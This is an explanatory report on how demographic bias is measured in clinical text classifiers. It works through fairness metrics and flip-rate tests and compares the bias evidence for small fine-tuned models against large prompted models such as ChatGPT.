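# Bias in clinical text classification: large language models compared with small fine-tuned models

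## Two ways to label a clinical note, and what bias means here

Clinical text classification means using software to sort medical notes, or sentences from them, into categories such as "has metastatic cancer" or "has no housing". Most recent systems use language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text. A hospital can train a small model on labelled examples of one task, or it can give a large general-purpose model written instructions instead of training it. Both kinds of model make mistakes, which may affect some patients more than others depending on their race, sex or age. Researchers have begun to compare the two on this point and so far disagree.

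### Notes and labels

A clinical note is free text that a doctor, nurse or social worker writes in a patient's record, such as an admission note, a progress note or a discharge summary. Sakai and Lam (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* that notes are full of jargon and abbreviations and that their format is often inconsistent. The rest of the record is mostly codes and fixed fields, which software can count directly.

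A hospital that searched its diagnostic codes for patients with no way to reach their appointments would find almost nobody. Transport is one of the social determinants of health, the living conditions that affect health, along with housing, work and social support. American diagnostic coding has had codes for such circumstances since 2015, but health systems make little use of them, according to *Applications of Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models* (Rajwal, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a review of 142 studies. *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* (Guevara, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared models with codes for cancer patients in Boston. Of 48 patients whose notes mentioned an adverse social circumstance, the models found 45 and the codes found one. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records*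 reports that at Nantes University Hospital in France, a model found some social information for 95.8% of patients, and the codes for 2.8%.

People can read the notes instead, but this is slow. In *Comparison of Prompt Engineering and Fine-Tuning Strategies in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Talukdar and colleagues, 2024), three medical fellows took six hours to check 188 discharge summaries for metastatic cancer, or about two minutes per summary. MIMIC-IV, the current version of a public, de-identified set of records from one Boston hospital, holds 331,794 discharge summaries. Checking them all at the same pace would take about 11,000 hours.

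Suppose a sentence in a cancer clinic's notes reads, "Pt is a widower, no car, missed last two radiotherapy visits." Guevara and colleagues used six labels (employment, housing, transportation, parental status, relationship and social support), and a sentence could have several. This one should get relationship and transportation. The labels a human annotator assigns become the reference labels, and researchers score a model against them.

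### Training a small model on the task

The usual small model in this field is a BERT-type model, named after a model that Google released in 2018. It has roughly 100 to 350 million parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Developers first pretrain it by hiding words in a very large body of text and adjusting the parameters until the model fills the gaps well. By then the model has learned a good deal about which words go together, but it has not yet learned to label notes with any particular list of social needs.

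Fine-tuning supplies the list. Guevara and colleagues started from 29,869 labelled training sentences, only about 3% of which mentioned any of the six topics. For each sentence, the model converts the words into a list of numbers, *h*, and a final layer computes a probability for each label:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here *w* and *b* are weights that the model learns for that label, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The training program uses *p* and the reference label *y* (1 if the label applies, 0 if it does not) to compute a loss, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which is small when the model gave the right answer a high probability. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this with more sentences.

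For the widower's note, the finished model might return 0.97 for relationship and 0.41 for transportation. With a cut-off of 0.5, the note loses its transportation label. The hospital could lower the cut-off to 0.4 to restore it, but this would cause more false alarms elsewhere.

Those two probabilities are invented, but the contrast between them is realistic. Guevara and colleagues trained a BERT-type model on a dataset that included 464 sentences about relationships and 41 about transport. Its F1 score was 0.96 for relationships and 0.50 for transport. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines sensitivity, the share of true cases the model finds, with precision, the share of its positive labels that are correct. The test set had only six transport sentences, so the 0.50 is a rough figure. Still, a model that learns from examples tends to do worst where examples are scarce, and that matters if the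 scarce examples come from one group of patients.

Adjusting every parameter takes more computing resources as models grow. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs far fewer because engineers freeze the pretrained weights and train only a small set of added ones. Suppose *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. LoRA replaces it with *W + BA*, where *B* has 1,000 rows and, say, 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Training then changes 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Guevara and colleagues used LoRA for the two largest of their five models, so those two had fewer trained parameters than the smallest model. Flan-T5 is a family of Google models that generate their output as text.

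| Model | Total parameters | Parameters trained |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 110 million | 110 million |
| Flan-T5 base | 250 million | 250 million |
| Flan-T5 large | 780 million | 780 million |
| Flan-T5 XL | 3 billion | 9.5 million |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 11 billion | 18 million |

All of these have been called "small". Zhang and colleagues use the word for BERT, which has 110 million parameters. Guevara and colleagues describe their fine-tuned Flan-T5 models as orders of magnitude smaller than the ChatGPT models they tested. But a Flan-T5 model with 11 billion parameters is a hundred times the size of BERT-base, and about a sixteenth of the 175 billion they list for GPT-3.5. Claims about "small" models are therefore hard to interpret without a parameter count.

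### Instructing a large model

A large prompted model is also pretrained, but on far more text and usually by predicting the next word. Its developers then train it to follow instructions. The hospital does no training itself and only prompts the model with the sentence about the widower and a list of the six labels, asking which labels apply. The model might output "RELATIONSHIP, TRANSPORTATION", and a few lines of code convert those words into labels.

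Prompting is called zero-shot when the prompt contains no labelled examples and few-shot when it contains a handful. The examples don't change the model's weights, so they affect only the answer to that prompt. Few-shot prompting can use far less labelled data than fine-tuning. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) compared models given at most 32 labelled sentences in the prompt with models fine-tuned on 3,543.

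Adding examples to the prompt usually helps. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, ran 95 large models on 87 clinical text tasks, and five randomly chosen examples raised the overall score of 91 of them. But in the metastatic cancer task of Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 reached an F1 score of 0.941 with the best zero-shot prompt and 0.824 with one example added. The one-example run also cut the notes shorter, which may account for part of the drop. A model that answers in words can also give an invalid answer, and Wu and colleagues found that several smaller and medically specialised models often did.

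A large language model normally has no cut-off to adjust, because it answers with a word rather than a probability. The prompt partly serves the same purpose. The best prompt in the cancer study told the model to answer "No" when the evidence was unclear, and a clinic more worried about missed cases could tell it to answer "Yes" instead. It is hard to know how much that would change the number of missed cases without trying it.

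### Stated facts and later events

The note states that the widower has no car, so finding this is extraction, and anyone can check the result by reading the same sentence. Other systems predict something that has not yet happened when the clinician writes the note. For example, *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) used notes to predict death in hospital and readmission within 30 days, and compared the results by age, gender and ethnicity. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a patient's notes so far to estimate the risk of type 2 diabetes at the next visit.

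A prediction task can easily become an extraction task by accident, because if the input includes a note from after the diagnosis, the model only has to find the word "diabetes". Chaturvedi and colleagues removed such notes and found that the date of the first diagnostic code was a poor guide to which ones to remove. That date did not match the first mention of the diagnosis in the text for about 25% of the diabetic patients at one hospital and 44% of those in MIMIC-IV.

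A subgroup gap is a difference in performance between groups of patients, and what it means depends on the kind of task. Suppose a model finds 90% of the transport problems stated in white patients' notes and 80% of those stated in Black patients' notes. If the reference labels are right, the gap comes from the model missing information that was in the notes, and a more accurate model would close it.

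Suppose instead that the same two figures are for predicting diabetes. The model may again have misread the notes, but the Black patients may also have had fewer earlier visits, which would leave fewer clues in their notes. The reference label is also less reliable, because a patient counts as diabetic only once diagnosed. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that patients of low socioeconomic status often miss routine screening, and a model cannot recover the result of a missed blood test by reading the notes more carefully.

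Extraction has a similar problem when the reference comes from outside the note. *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of a fine-tuned extraction system with patients' own answers to a confidential survey. Of 414 patients, 53 reported transport problems, and the system flagged none of them. This result does not separate misreadings from facts that no clinician wrote down. Benchmarks can also combine different kinds of error. The text classification category in *BRIDGE* includes both labels to determine and labels to predict, so an average over it cannot separate reading failures from unforeseeable events.

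### What counts as bias

In this report, bias means either of two measurable things. A model is biased if it misses more true cases or raises more false alarms in one group than in another. It is also biased if its label changes when someone adds or swaps a demographic word and changes nothing else in the text. Guevara and colleagues tested for the second kind by having GPT-4 insert such words into sentences, so that a "widower" became a "Hispanic widower".

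A model can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Its labels might stay the same when the word "Hispanic" is added to a note, but it might still miss more transport problems among Hispanic patients because clinicians describe those problems in phrases that were rare in its training data. Or the added word might change some labels from right to wrong and as many others from wrong to right, leaving the error rates unchanged.

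Unequal errors could do harm, for example, when software looks for stigmatising language, meaning wording that casts a patient in a negative light, such as "noncompliant" for someone who could not afford the drug. If the software misses more of this language in one group's notes, more of it stays in that group's records. Chen and colleagues cite research in which physicians who read stigmatising notes formed more negative attitudes towards the patient and treated pain less aggressively.

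The clearest example of a label changing with a demographic word comes from treatment advice, a related use of the same models. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* evaluated three Chinese large language models and found that one of them, Qwen, suggested lower pain medication needs for women. The equivalent in note labelling would be a widower dropping off the social worker's call list because his note says he is Hispanic.

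This kind of test is easier to interpret for extraction than for prediction. Being Hispanic has no bearing on whether the note records that the widower has a car. But his age is relevant to his risk of dying in hospital, so a model that didn't use it would predict worse.

### What researchers have studied

Sakai and Lam reviewed 65 papers on health text classification, published between 2020 and the third quarter of 2024. Clinical notes were the most common kind of text, over 80% of the studies used English data, and 29 papers aimed to support clinical decisions. The tasks included identifying whether an epilepsy patient had recently had seizures, extracting the stage of a cancer from a pathology report, and detecting falls in the progress notes of a Brazilian hospital. Fine-tuning was the most common approach, used in 35 papers, while 17 used prompting. Closed commercial models, mainly GPT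 models, did best in 12 of those 17.

Sakai and Lam include BERT among "large language models", so their conclusion that such models beat older methods is not specifically about large prompted models. They also recorded only the best-performing approach in each paper, so their counts leave out the other approaches researchers tried. Their search ended in September 2024, before the release of today's models.

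The literature on fairness is thin. Sakai and Lam list "minimal attention to bias and fairness assessment" among the gaps they found. In the narrower field of social determinants, only 28 of the 142 studies that Rajwal and colleagues reviewed involved large language models of any kind. In August 2026, Xue, Chayko and Singh still described fairness testing of stigmatising-language detectors as limited (*Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*).

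This small body of work contains three views. Guevara and colleagues hold that small fine-tuned models are less biased, because theirs changed their labels less often than ChatGPT models did when a demographic word appeared. Chen and colleagues concluded the opposite, because error rates differed less by sex, age and race when they prompted a large model than when they fine-tuned a smaller one. The third view is that the task and the records matter more than the type of model. Results from Chaturvedi and colleagues support this view, since the gaps between subgroups differed between two hospitals' notes.

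## How differences between patient groups are measured

The studies behind these three views did not all measure the same thing, and the same is true of the wider field. Huang, Galal and colleagues (2022) reviewed 12 studies in *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*. Five compared sensitivity or miss rates, and four compared accuracy. Nine of the 12 used only one measure.

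Most of these measures are ratios of counts. Suppose a hospital uses a model to flag notes that mention a transport problem, and annotators have given every note a reference label. Group A has 1,000 notes, of which 200 mention a transport problem. The model correctly flags 170 of these and wrongly flags 40 other notes. Group B has 200 notes, of which 20 mention a transport problem. The model correctly flags 14 of these and wrongly flags 9 other notes.

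### Error rates in each group

A flagged note is a true positive (TP) if it mentions a transport problem and a false positive (FP) if it doesn't. An unflagged note is a false negative (FN) if it mentions a transport problem and a true negative (TN) if it doesn't. Prevalence is the share of all notes that mention a transport problem.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all notes | 200/1,000 = 0.20 | 20/200 = 0.10 |
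| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 170/200 = 0.85 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 40/800 = 0.05 | 9/180 = 0.05 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 170/210 = 0.81 | 14/23 = 0.61 |
| Rate of positive labels | (TP + FP) / all notes | 210/1,000 = 0.21 | 23/200 = 0.115 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all notes | 930/1,000 = 0.93 | 185/200 = 0.925 |

The model misses 15% of the transport problems in group A and 30% in group B. Group B has only 20 positive notes, so catching three more of them would close the gap. Precision matters most to the social worker who phones the flagged patients, because about one in five calls to group A and two in five calls to group B are unnecessary.

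Accuracy is almost the same in both groups because most notes mention no transport problem and the model classifies nearly all of those correctly. The transport problems it misses therefore have little effect on overall accuracy. A hospital that compared only accuracy would conclude that the model treats the groups alike.

### The fairness conditions

A fairness condition states which of these rates must be equal across groups. Let Y be the reference label and Ŷ the model's label, each 1 for positive and 0 for negative, and let G be the patient group. Then P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) is group A's sensitivity, the probability that the model flags a truly positive note from that group.

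Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed this condition for decisions where a positive label is an advantage, such as loan approval. A place on the social worker's call list is also an advantage, and the example model fails the condition by 0.15.

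Equalised odds, from the same paper, requires the same false positive rate as well:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The example model meets this for y = 0 and fails it for y = 1. False positives matter more when the label can do harm. Goodman-Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* about the consequences of misclassifying patients on a characteristic as stigmatised as injecting drugs.

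Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of notes in each group, whatever the truth:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Here the shares are 0.21 and 0.115. To meet the condition by matching group A's rate, the hospital would have to flag 42 notes in group B, where only 20 mention a problem. Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to this condition. First, a perfect model would fail it, because it would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B. Second, a model could pass by flagging the right notes in one group and the wrong notes in the other, as long as the percentages matched.

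Predictive parity requires the same precision:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The example model fails this too, at 0.81 against 0.61.

Calibration by group applies to the model's score S, such as a probability between 0 and 1, before anyone turns it into a label. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines it as the requirement that a given score carries the same chance of a positive in each group:

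P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

A stricter version of calibration also requires the score to match the actual risk, so that 30% of the notes with a score of 0.3 are positive. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that calibration does not depend on a cut-off, but it does need scores, which a large prompted model normally doesn't give. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues reported the area under the ROC curve, which also needs probabilities, only for the models they had not prompted.

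Calibration does not guarantee predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of notes scored 0.6 are positive and 90% of notes scored 0.9 are positive. If group A's flagged notes are split evenly between the two scores, their precision is 0.75. If group B's flagged notes all score 0.6, their precision is 0.60.

### Why the conditions conflict

Precision depends on how common the problem is as well as on how well the model reads. With prevalence *p*:

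precision = (*p* × sensitivity) / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate]

Suppose an engineer raises group B's sensitivity to group A's level. The model then finds 17 of the 20 problems in group B, still with 9 false alarms, and precision rises from 0.61 to 17/26, or 0.65. Group A's precision is still 0.81. The model now satisfies equalised odds, but 0.16 of the original 0.20 gap in precision remains because transport problems are rarer in group B.

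The shares of the gap due to prevalence and sensitivity depend slightly on which is changed first. If group B instead had group A's prevalence and kept its own sensitivity, 40 of its 200 notes would be positive. The model would correctly flag 28 of them and wrongly flag 8 other notes, giving a precision of 0.78. Prevalence therefore accounts for between 78% and 84% of the gap, and sensitivity for the rest.

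The F1 score has the same weakness because precision is part of it. In the example, F1 is 0.83 for group A and 0.65 for group B, and increasing group B's sensitivity to 0.85 would raise its F1 only to 0.74. In the data Chen and colleagues used, annotators marked 72% of the sentences about Black patients as stigmatising and 55% of those about Asian patients. A model with the same sensitivity and false positive rate for both groups would still have some gap in F1.

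Chouldechova rearranges the precision formula to show the conflict directly:

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × sensitivity

To match group A's sensitivity and precision in group B, the model would need a false positive rate of (0.1/0.9) × (0.19/0.81) × 0.85, or about 0.022, which is 4 false alarms among 180 negative notes. Group A's rate is 0.05, so equalised odds would fail. When prevalence differs between groups, a model can have equal precision, sensitivity and false positive rates across them only if it raises no false alarms or identifies none of the positive notes.

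Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds even more sharply. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.05 in both groups, the model would flag 21% of group A and 13% of group B. Those shares could match only if sensitivity equalled the false positive rate, which would make the model no better than chance.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica had called it biased because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both sets of figures were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision for both groups had to have unequal error rates. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan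 (2016) proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Apart from special cases such as perfect prediction, a score calibrated within each group cannot also have the same average in both groups among people with the outcome and the same average in both groups among people without it.

A report that a model "fails a fairness test" means little without knowing which test was used and how prevalence differed between the patient groups. Almost any imperfect model will fail at least one test if there are enough to choose from.

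### Several groups, one number

With two groups, the subgroup gap is a subtraction. With five racial categories there are ten possible pairs, and researchers usually want one figure to put in a table. Some take the largest difference, the highest group's value minus the lowest. Others measure each group's distance from the median group. *CheXclusion* (2020), a study of chest X-ray classifiers, used this formula for sensitivity:

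gap for group *j* = sensitivity in group *j* − median sensitivity across all groups

For age and race, Chen and colleagues measured each group's difference from the median and reported the largest absolute value. For sex, they used the plain difference between men and women. These measures are on different scales, because two racial groups that are each 0.05 from the median, on opposite sides, are 0.10 apart. An absolute value also does not show which group is worse off.

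A third option is to use a ratio. Goodman-Meza and colleagues divided each group's value by the best group's and treated a ratio of at least 0.80 as acceptable. This "80% rule" comes from law, where Hardt and colleagues describe it as applying to the rate of positive decisions. It can give inconsistent results when applied to other measures. In the worked example, the ratio of sensitivities is 0.70/0.85, or 0.82, which passes. The ratio of miss rates is 0.15/0.30, or 0.50, which is far below the threshold, even though both ratios describe the same misses.

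A ratio of positive labels has the same problem. Group B's rate divided by group A's is 0.55, but if the hospital counts negative labels instead, the ratio is 0.89. Goodman-Meza and colleagues seem to have counted negative labels in their paper. They report a demographic parity figure of 0.579 for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients, but their other figures imply that the model labelled 42% of these patients positive, so 0.579 must be the share labelled negative. Counting positive labels instead changes the reported ratio from 0.66 to 0.28 and makes non-Indigenous patients the group with the lower rate.

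The choice of summary can also reorder models. Here are three invented ones, with their sensitivity in three groups of patients:

| Model | Sensitivity by group | Largest difference | Largest distance from median | Lowest ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90, 0.90, 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| Y | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Z | 0.50, 0.45, 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.76 |

From fairest to least fair, the order is Z, X, Y by largest difference; Z, Y, X by distance from the median; and X, Y, Z by ratio. Only X passes the 0.80 cut-off. Z ranks first on two of the three measures even though it finds no more than half of the problems in any group. This is a good reason to report each group's sensitivity beside any summary measure.

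In *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021) recommend reporting results for each group, partly because averaging shrinks a gap that affects only one group. If a model has a sensitivity of 0.90 in nine groups and 0.70 in a tenth, the average difference between pairs of groups is only 0.04. They also found that some popular measures add up the gaps without dividing by the number of groups, so the total grows as researchers split patients into more groups. Using the largest gap avoids the shrinkage from averaging, but it tends to pick out chance variation. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) show that common summaries overstate the true differences, most of all when some groups are small.

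Looking at race and sex separately can miss a gap completely. Suppose Black men, white men, Black women and white women each have 100 positive notes, and sensitivity is 0.90 for Black men and white women but 0.70 for Black women and white men. Sensitivity is then 0.80 for each race and each sex. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives these four intersectional groups as an example and compares them by the largest difference. But combining characteristics makes small groups hard to avoid, because each further split leaves fewer patients to count. Lum and colleagues note that in a standard income dataset, many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contain a single person.

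### Changing a word and checking the label

A counterfactual test, such as the one that turned a "widower" into a "Hispanic widower", needs no comparison between real groups of patients. Researchers run the model on both versions of each text and count the flips, meaning the pairs whose labels differ:

flip rate = pairs in which the two labels differ / all pairs

The test doesn't need reference labels, so a hospital can run it on unannotated notes. But without labels, the hospital can't tell whether a flip corrected an error or introduced one.

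Language models sometimes change their answers when the wording of a question changes, even if the patient's details stay the same. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the large model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead kept the gender and paraphrased one sentence in each question, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. Without the second figure, a reader would probably take the first as evidence of gender bias.

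So the test needs a control edit, a change that should make no difference. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), which applies such tests to reports of violence, swaps "said" for "stated" and "Monday" for "Tuesday". It also swaps "two" for "three", but what counts as neutral depends on the task, and that swap would be a poor control for a note about how many radiotherapy visits a patient missed. For the widower, the control might be "Pt is a left-handed widower". If "Hispanic" flips 6% of labels and "left-handed" flips 5%, only the extra percentage point might be bias.

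The control edit should also be about as large as the demographic one. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of text they paraphrased from 5% to 60%, a smaller model's flip rate on one triage question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word demographic change with a rewritten paragraph would therefore make the model look less biased than it is.

Many models choose their words partly at random, so their answers vary even when the input doesn't. Running the same text several times measures this variation, but it is not a sufficient control. Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model, and in 14 the edit's effect was larger than the random variation. In 12 of those 14, it was no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

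Without a control, it is hard to tell why a model's answers change. *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) added descriptions such as "a 45-year-old Black male" to the start of 150 exam questions and found that six models changed 20.3% of their answers. It compared these answers with those to the original questions but didn't test a neutral prefix, and it used a setting that makes answers vary between runs. Some prefixes also contradicted the case, as in "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman". The answers may have changed because of the stated race or sex, or because the sentence was garbled.

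Even with a good control, a flip rate doesn't show the direction of the changes. If "Hispanic" and "left-handed" each flip 50 labels in 1,000, the rates match, but "Hispanic" might remove 45 transport labels and add 5 while "left-handed" removes 25 and adds 25. A flip rate also misses changes in probability that don't cross the cut-off, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.85. In a test on short biographies, Yang and colleagues found that changing a man to a woman consistently lowered a model's probability for "professor" and raised it for "nurse", but the extra flips came to only 0.7 percentage points. They could detect the shift because they had the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often withhold.

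A paraphrase may also slightly change the meaning, which would inflate the control's flip rate and hide a real effect. Yang and colleagues therefore caution that a result no larger than the control's does not prove the absence of bias.

### Flips without gaps, and gaps without flips

The model in the worked example could have a flip rate of zero even though its sensitivity is 0.85 in one group and 0.70 in the other. This would happen if the word "Hispanic" had no effect on its predictions and it missed the six notes in group B only because they all say "relies on church van", a phrase that was not in its training data.

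A model with a flip rate of zero may still be influenced by ethnicity because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, other details can stand in for a protected characteristic. For example, if a note mentions an interpreter, a test that swaps only the word "Hispanic" leaves that mention in place. *Belief-Sim* (2026), a study of susceptibility to misinformation, notes the same limitation of its own flip rates.

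Conversely, a model can have no gap in sensitivity even though a patient's recorded ethnicity affects its labels. Suppose two new groups, one white and one Hispanic, each have 100 positive notes, and the model finds 80 in each. The gap in sensitivity is zero. If "Hispanic" is then replaced with "white" in the Hispanic patients' notes and the model finds 95, the flip rate is 15%, with every flip from negative to positive. The word "Hispanic" had made the model miss 15 notes, but the gap was hidden because these patients' clinicians happened to describe transport problems more plainly. If those clinicians wrote less plainly, a gap would appear.

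These invented examples show that the findings of Guevara and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues could both be correct, because one type of model could change its labels less often but have the larger gap in error rates.

### Measures for extraction and for prediction

For extraction, the most useful measures are the gaps between groups in sensitivity and false positive rate, because a good enough model can close both however much prevalence differs. Precision is worth reporting because it determines how many flagged patients staff will check unnecessarily, but a precision gap is not evidence that the model extracts information less well for one group unless the analysis has accounted for prevalence. Demographic parity, which requires equal flagging rates across groups, is a poor target because patients in one group may really have more transport problems. A counterfactual test with a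 control edit is a good addition.

For prediction, researchers can start by checking calibration in each group, because a clinician who sees a 30% risk of readmission needs that figure to mean the same whichever group the patient belongs to. Calibration is not enough, because a model that gave everyone in a group that group's average risk would be calibrated but would not help a clinician choose between patients in the group. Researchers can also measure the probability, within each group, that a randomly chosen patient who was readmitted scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who was not. If the hospital gives extra help only to patients who score above a cut-off, sensitivity at that cut-off shows what share of the readmitted patients in each group the model flagged. Flip rates are harder to use here, since a patient's age may rightly affect the prediction.

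The usefulness of calibration also depends on which outcome the scores are checked against. Huang and colleagues include a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a tool that predicted patients' future health spending. At the same risk score, Black patients were in worse health than white patients. Checking the scores against spending alone could not have revealed this difference.

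## The case that small fine-tuned models are less biased

People who expect small fine-tuned models to be less biased base their argument on how each type of model is trained. Guevara and colleagues start from the well-documented finding that language models absorb the prejudices in their training text, much of which comes from the web for a general-purpose model. If web pages often mention Hispanic people alongside poverty, the model may treat the word "Hispanic" as weak evidence that a patient has a transport problem. Fine-tuning corrects a model on thousands of labelled sentences, so it should learn to rely on phrases such as "no car" and respond less to a patient's race or sex.

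### How task training could reduce flips

The fine-tuning procedure shows when this should happen. With the loss function described earlier, each training sentence changes the weight on feature *j* like this:

new w_j = old w_j − η(p − y)h_j

Here η is a small step size, *p* is the model's probability and *y* is the reference label. As a simplification, suppose that *h_j* is 1 when a sentence contains "Hispanic" and 0 otherwise. The reference label for "Hispanic man, drives himself to clinic" is 0, so if the model gives it a transport probability of 0.30, the weight falls by 0.30η. The corrections balance out only when the model's average probability across all the "Hispanic" sentences equals the share of them that mention a transport problem. Fine-tuning should therefore weaken an association learned from the web that doesn't hold in the hospital's notes.

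It can't fade if the word never appears in training, because *h_j* is then always 0. Of the 462 patients whose notes Guevara and colleagues used for training, 8 were Hispanic and 24 were Black, so their models had few examples from which to unlearn anything about either group.

Training can also reduce flips without changing how a model treats race. Suppose the word "Hispanic" lowers the score *w·h + b* by 1 in two models. The first has learned the task well and gives the widower's sentence a score of 4 without the word, so adding it moves the probability from 0.98 to 0.95. The second gives the sentence a score of only 0.3, so adding the word moves the probability from 0.57 to 0.33, across the cut-off of 0.5. Only the second model's label flips, although the word lowers both scores by the same amount.

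### The Boston experiment

A January 2024 result from Guevara and colleagues established this view. Two annotators labelled 800 notes from 770 cancer patients who had received radiotherapy in Boston. One task was to find any mention of the six social determinants, including neutral ones such as being married. The other was to find only adverse mentions, such as being widowed or out of work. On the 300 notes that both annotators labelled, their agreement was 0.86 for any mention and 0.76 for adverse mentions, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

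On real notes held back from training, the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 had an F1 score, averaged across labels, of 0.70 for any mention, compared with 0.53 for BERT. For adverse mentions, the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 scored 0.69 and BERT scored 0.64. These two Flan-T5 models were then compared with ChatGPT.

The researchers could not send real patient notes to ChatGPT, so they had GPT-3.5 write substitute sentences and checked them by hand. They kept 480 that mentioned a social determinant, of which 289 contained an adverse mention. At detecting any mention of a social determinant, the fine-tuned model scored 0.92 and GPT-4, with ten examples in the prompt, scored 0.88. GPT-4 did better on adverse mentions, scoring 0.90 to the fine-tuned model's 0.86.

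For the bias test, they prompted GPT-4 to insert a race or ethnicity and a gender into these sentences. After another manual check, 419 pairs remained for any mention and 253 for adverse mentions. The table gives the flip rates, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Task | Pairs | Fine-tuned model | Its flips | ChatGPT's flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention | 419 | Flan-T5, 11 billion | 60 (14.3%) | 90 (21.5%) |
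| Adverse mention | 253 | Flan-T5, 3 billion | 25 (9.9%) | 46 (18.2%) |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.007 and p = 0.005). The two results are not independent, though, because every adverse mention is also a mention and the 253 sentences come from the same set. In the any-mention task, ChatGPT changed its label more often when the inserted gender was female than when it was male. In both types of model, Hispanic descriptors caused the most label changes for any mention and Black descriptors caused the most for adverse mentions, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

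### Reading the flip rates

The experiment had no control edit, so ChatGPT's extra flips may reflect a greater sensitivity to any rewording. If so, the share of flips due to race or gender could be the same in both models, or larger in the fine-tuned one.

The breakdown by label suggests general instability, at least for the any-mention task. ChatGPT flipped on 27 of the 48 sentences about social support. The fine-tuned model flipped on at most 6 of them, since its highest rate in any category was 13 of 90, for employment. On the other 371 sentences, ChatGPT flipped on 63 (17.0%) and the fine-tuned model on between 54 and 60 (14.6% to 16.2%). Excluding the social support sentences therefore shrinks the gap between the models from 7.2 percentage points to at most 2.4.

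The GPT models also handled the social support label badly, with F1 scores between 0.49 and 0.61, against 0.77 for the fine-tuned model. The category is vague, and the fine-tuned model was trained on 234 sentences showing what the annotators meant by it. ChatGPT was given at most a few examples, so its classifications of many of these sentences were probably borderline and easily changed by an extra word. Guevara and colleagues suggest that including the annotation guidelines in the prompt could improve its performance. The adverse-mention result holds up better, since the same arithmetic leaves a gap of at least 5 of the original 8.3 points.

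The researchers couldn't generate good sentences without any social determinant, so they didn't give ChatGPT the "none of these" label that the fine-tuned models had. This could have raised ChatGPT's flip rate, because a forced choice between two poor options is easily changed, or lowered it, because ChatGPT couldn't flip to "none". More importantly, the test left out sentences with no social determinant, which are the most common in practice. Adding "Black" or "Hispanic" to such a sentence might make a model label a social problem that isn't there.

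Synthetic sentences may have made the fine-tuned model look better too. The best any-mention model was trained partly on sentences written by GPT-3.5, and its average F1 score was 0.70 on real notes but 0.92 on the synthetic test. Its labels might be less stable on the abbreviations and fragments in real records. The researchers suspected that ChatGPT would also do worse on real notes, so it's hard to predict how the difference between the two models would change.

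The test set of real notes covered 154 patients, of whom 8 were Black and one was Hispanic. These groups were too small to compare sensitivity, so the test could not show whether the fine-tuned models' error rates were also more equal across groups.

Finally, the experiment provides little evidence about the models that most hospitals would call small. BERT was tested for accuracy but not for bias, and the models tested for bias were far larger. There is also no flip rate for Flan-T5 before fine-tuning, so the effect of fine-tuning can't be separated from the other differences between Flan-T5 and ChatGPT.

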